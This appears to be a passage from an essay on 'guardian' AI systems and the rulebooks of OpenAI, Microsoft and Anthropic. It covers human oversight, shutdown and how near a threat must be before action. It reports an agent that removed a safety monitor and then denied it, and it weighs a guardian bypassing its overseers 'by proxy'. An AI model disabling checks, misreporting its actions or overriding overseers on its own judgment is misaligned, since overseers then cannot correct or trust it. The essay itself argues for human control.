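This principle covers the case in which a guardian is most certain and therefore most dangerous. A 99 per cent forecast would give the machine a better argument to put to its overseers, but no right to bypass them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides" what "future society should choose". He also notes a new rule that GPT should not evade restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. That rule would forbid, at least without permission, the "self-defence by proxy" that Grimal and Pollard would allow.

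Other parts of the document are less reassuring for people who live near a suspected laboratory. GPT needs explicit permission for side effects that harm others beyond what social norms allow. But Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI moved its principle on side effects down to a level where users can override it. Stricter rules on harm still apply above that level, so the change may make little practical difference, but it shows how easily a company can revise such a rule. OpenAI updated the document twice in 2026 without needing anyone else's agreement.

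Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft runs to 37 pages and is meant to guide models from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The trade magazine THE Journal reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Its drafters were presumably thinking of office software, but for a guardian, failing at the task could mean failing to prevent a pandemic. Microsoft's draft is the bluntest of the three about accepting that kind of loss.

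Suppose a model that processes orders for a chemical supplier notices purchases that match the covert laboratory. Under any of the three sets of rules, it should stop helping with the orders and tell the people it works for. It should not break into the laboratory's computers or trick someone else into raiding the laboratory. This is close to the lowest step of the graduated rule, except that the model warns its own users rather than a foreign government.

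The companies' rules therefore come closest to the standard of human authorisation, and they have the same gap. If a government lawfully ordered a model to run a guardian, the rules on oversight would require the model to let officials stop it. But the rules do not specify how close a threat must be before those officials approve a seizure. The companies prohibit some uses outright, but none has published an imminence test.

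The models also don't reliably follow the rules. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" its document. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), the company disclosed a week before the October update that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A guardian that did the same would have disabled the check meant to catch its mistakes, so its builders would be wise to rely on safeguards that the model cannot disable.

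Published rules may not cover the deployments where a guardian is most likely to appear. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department labelled the company a supply chain risk. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, points out that Claude's constitution played no part in the dispute because it does not govern military deployments. Anthropic's limits were in a contract. A guardian on Goertzel's model would need mass surveillance and machines that use force without human approval, so a government that wanted one would have to find a supplier willing to omit both limits from its contract.
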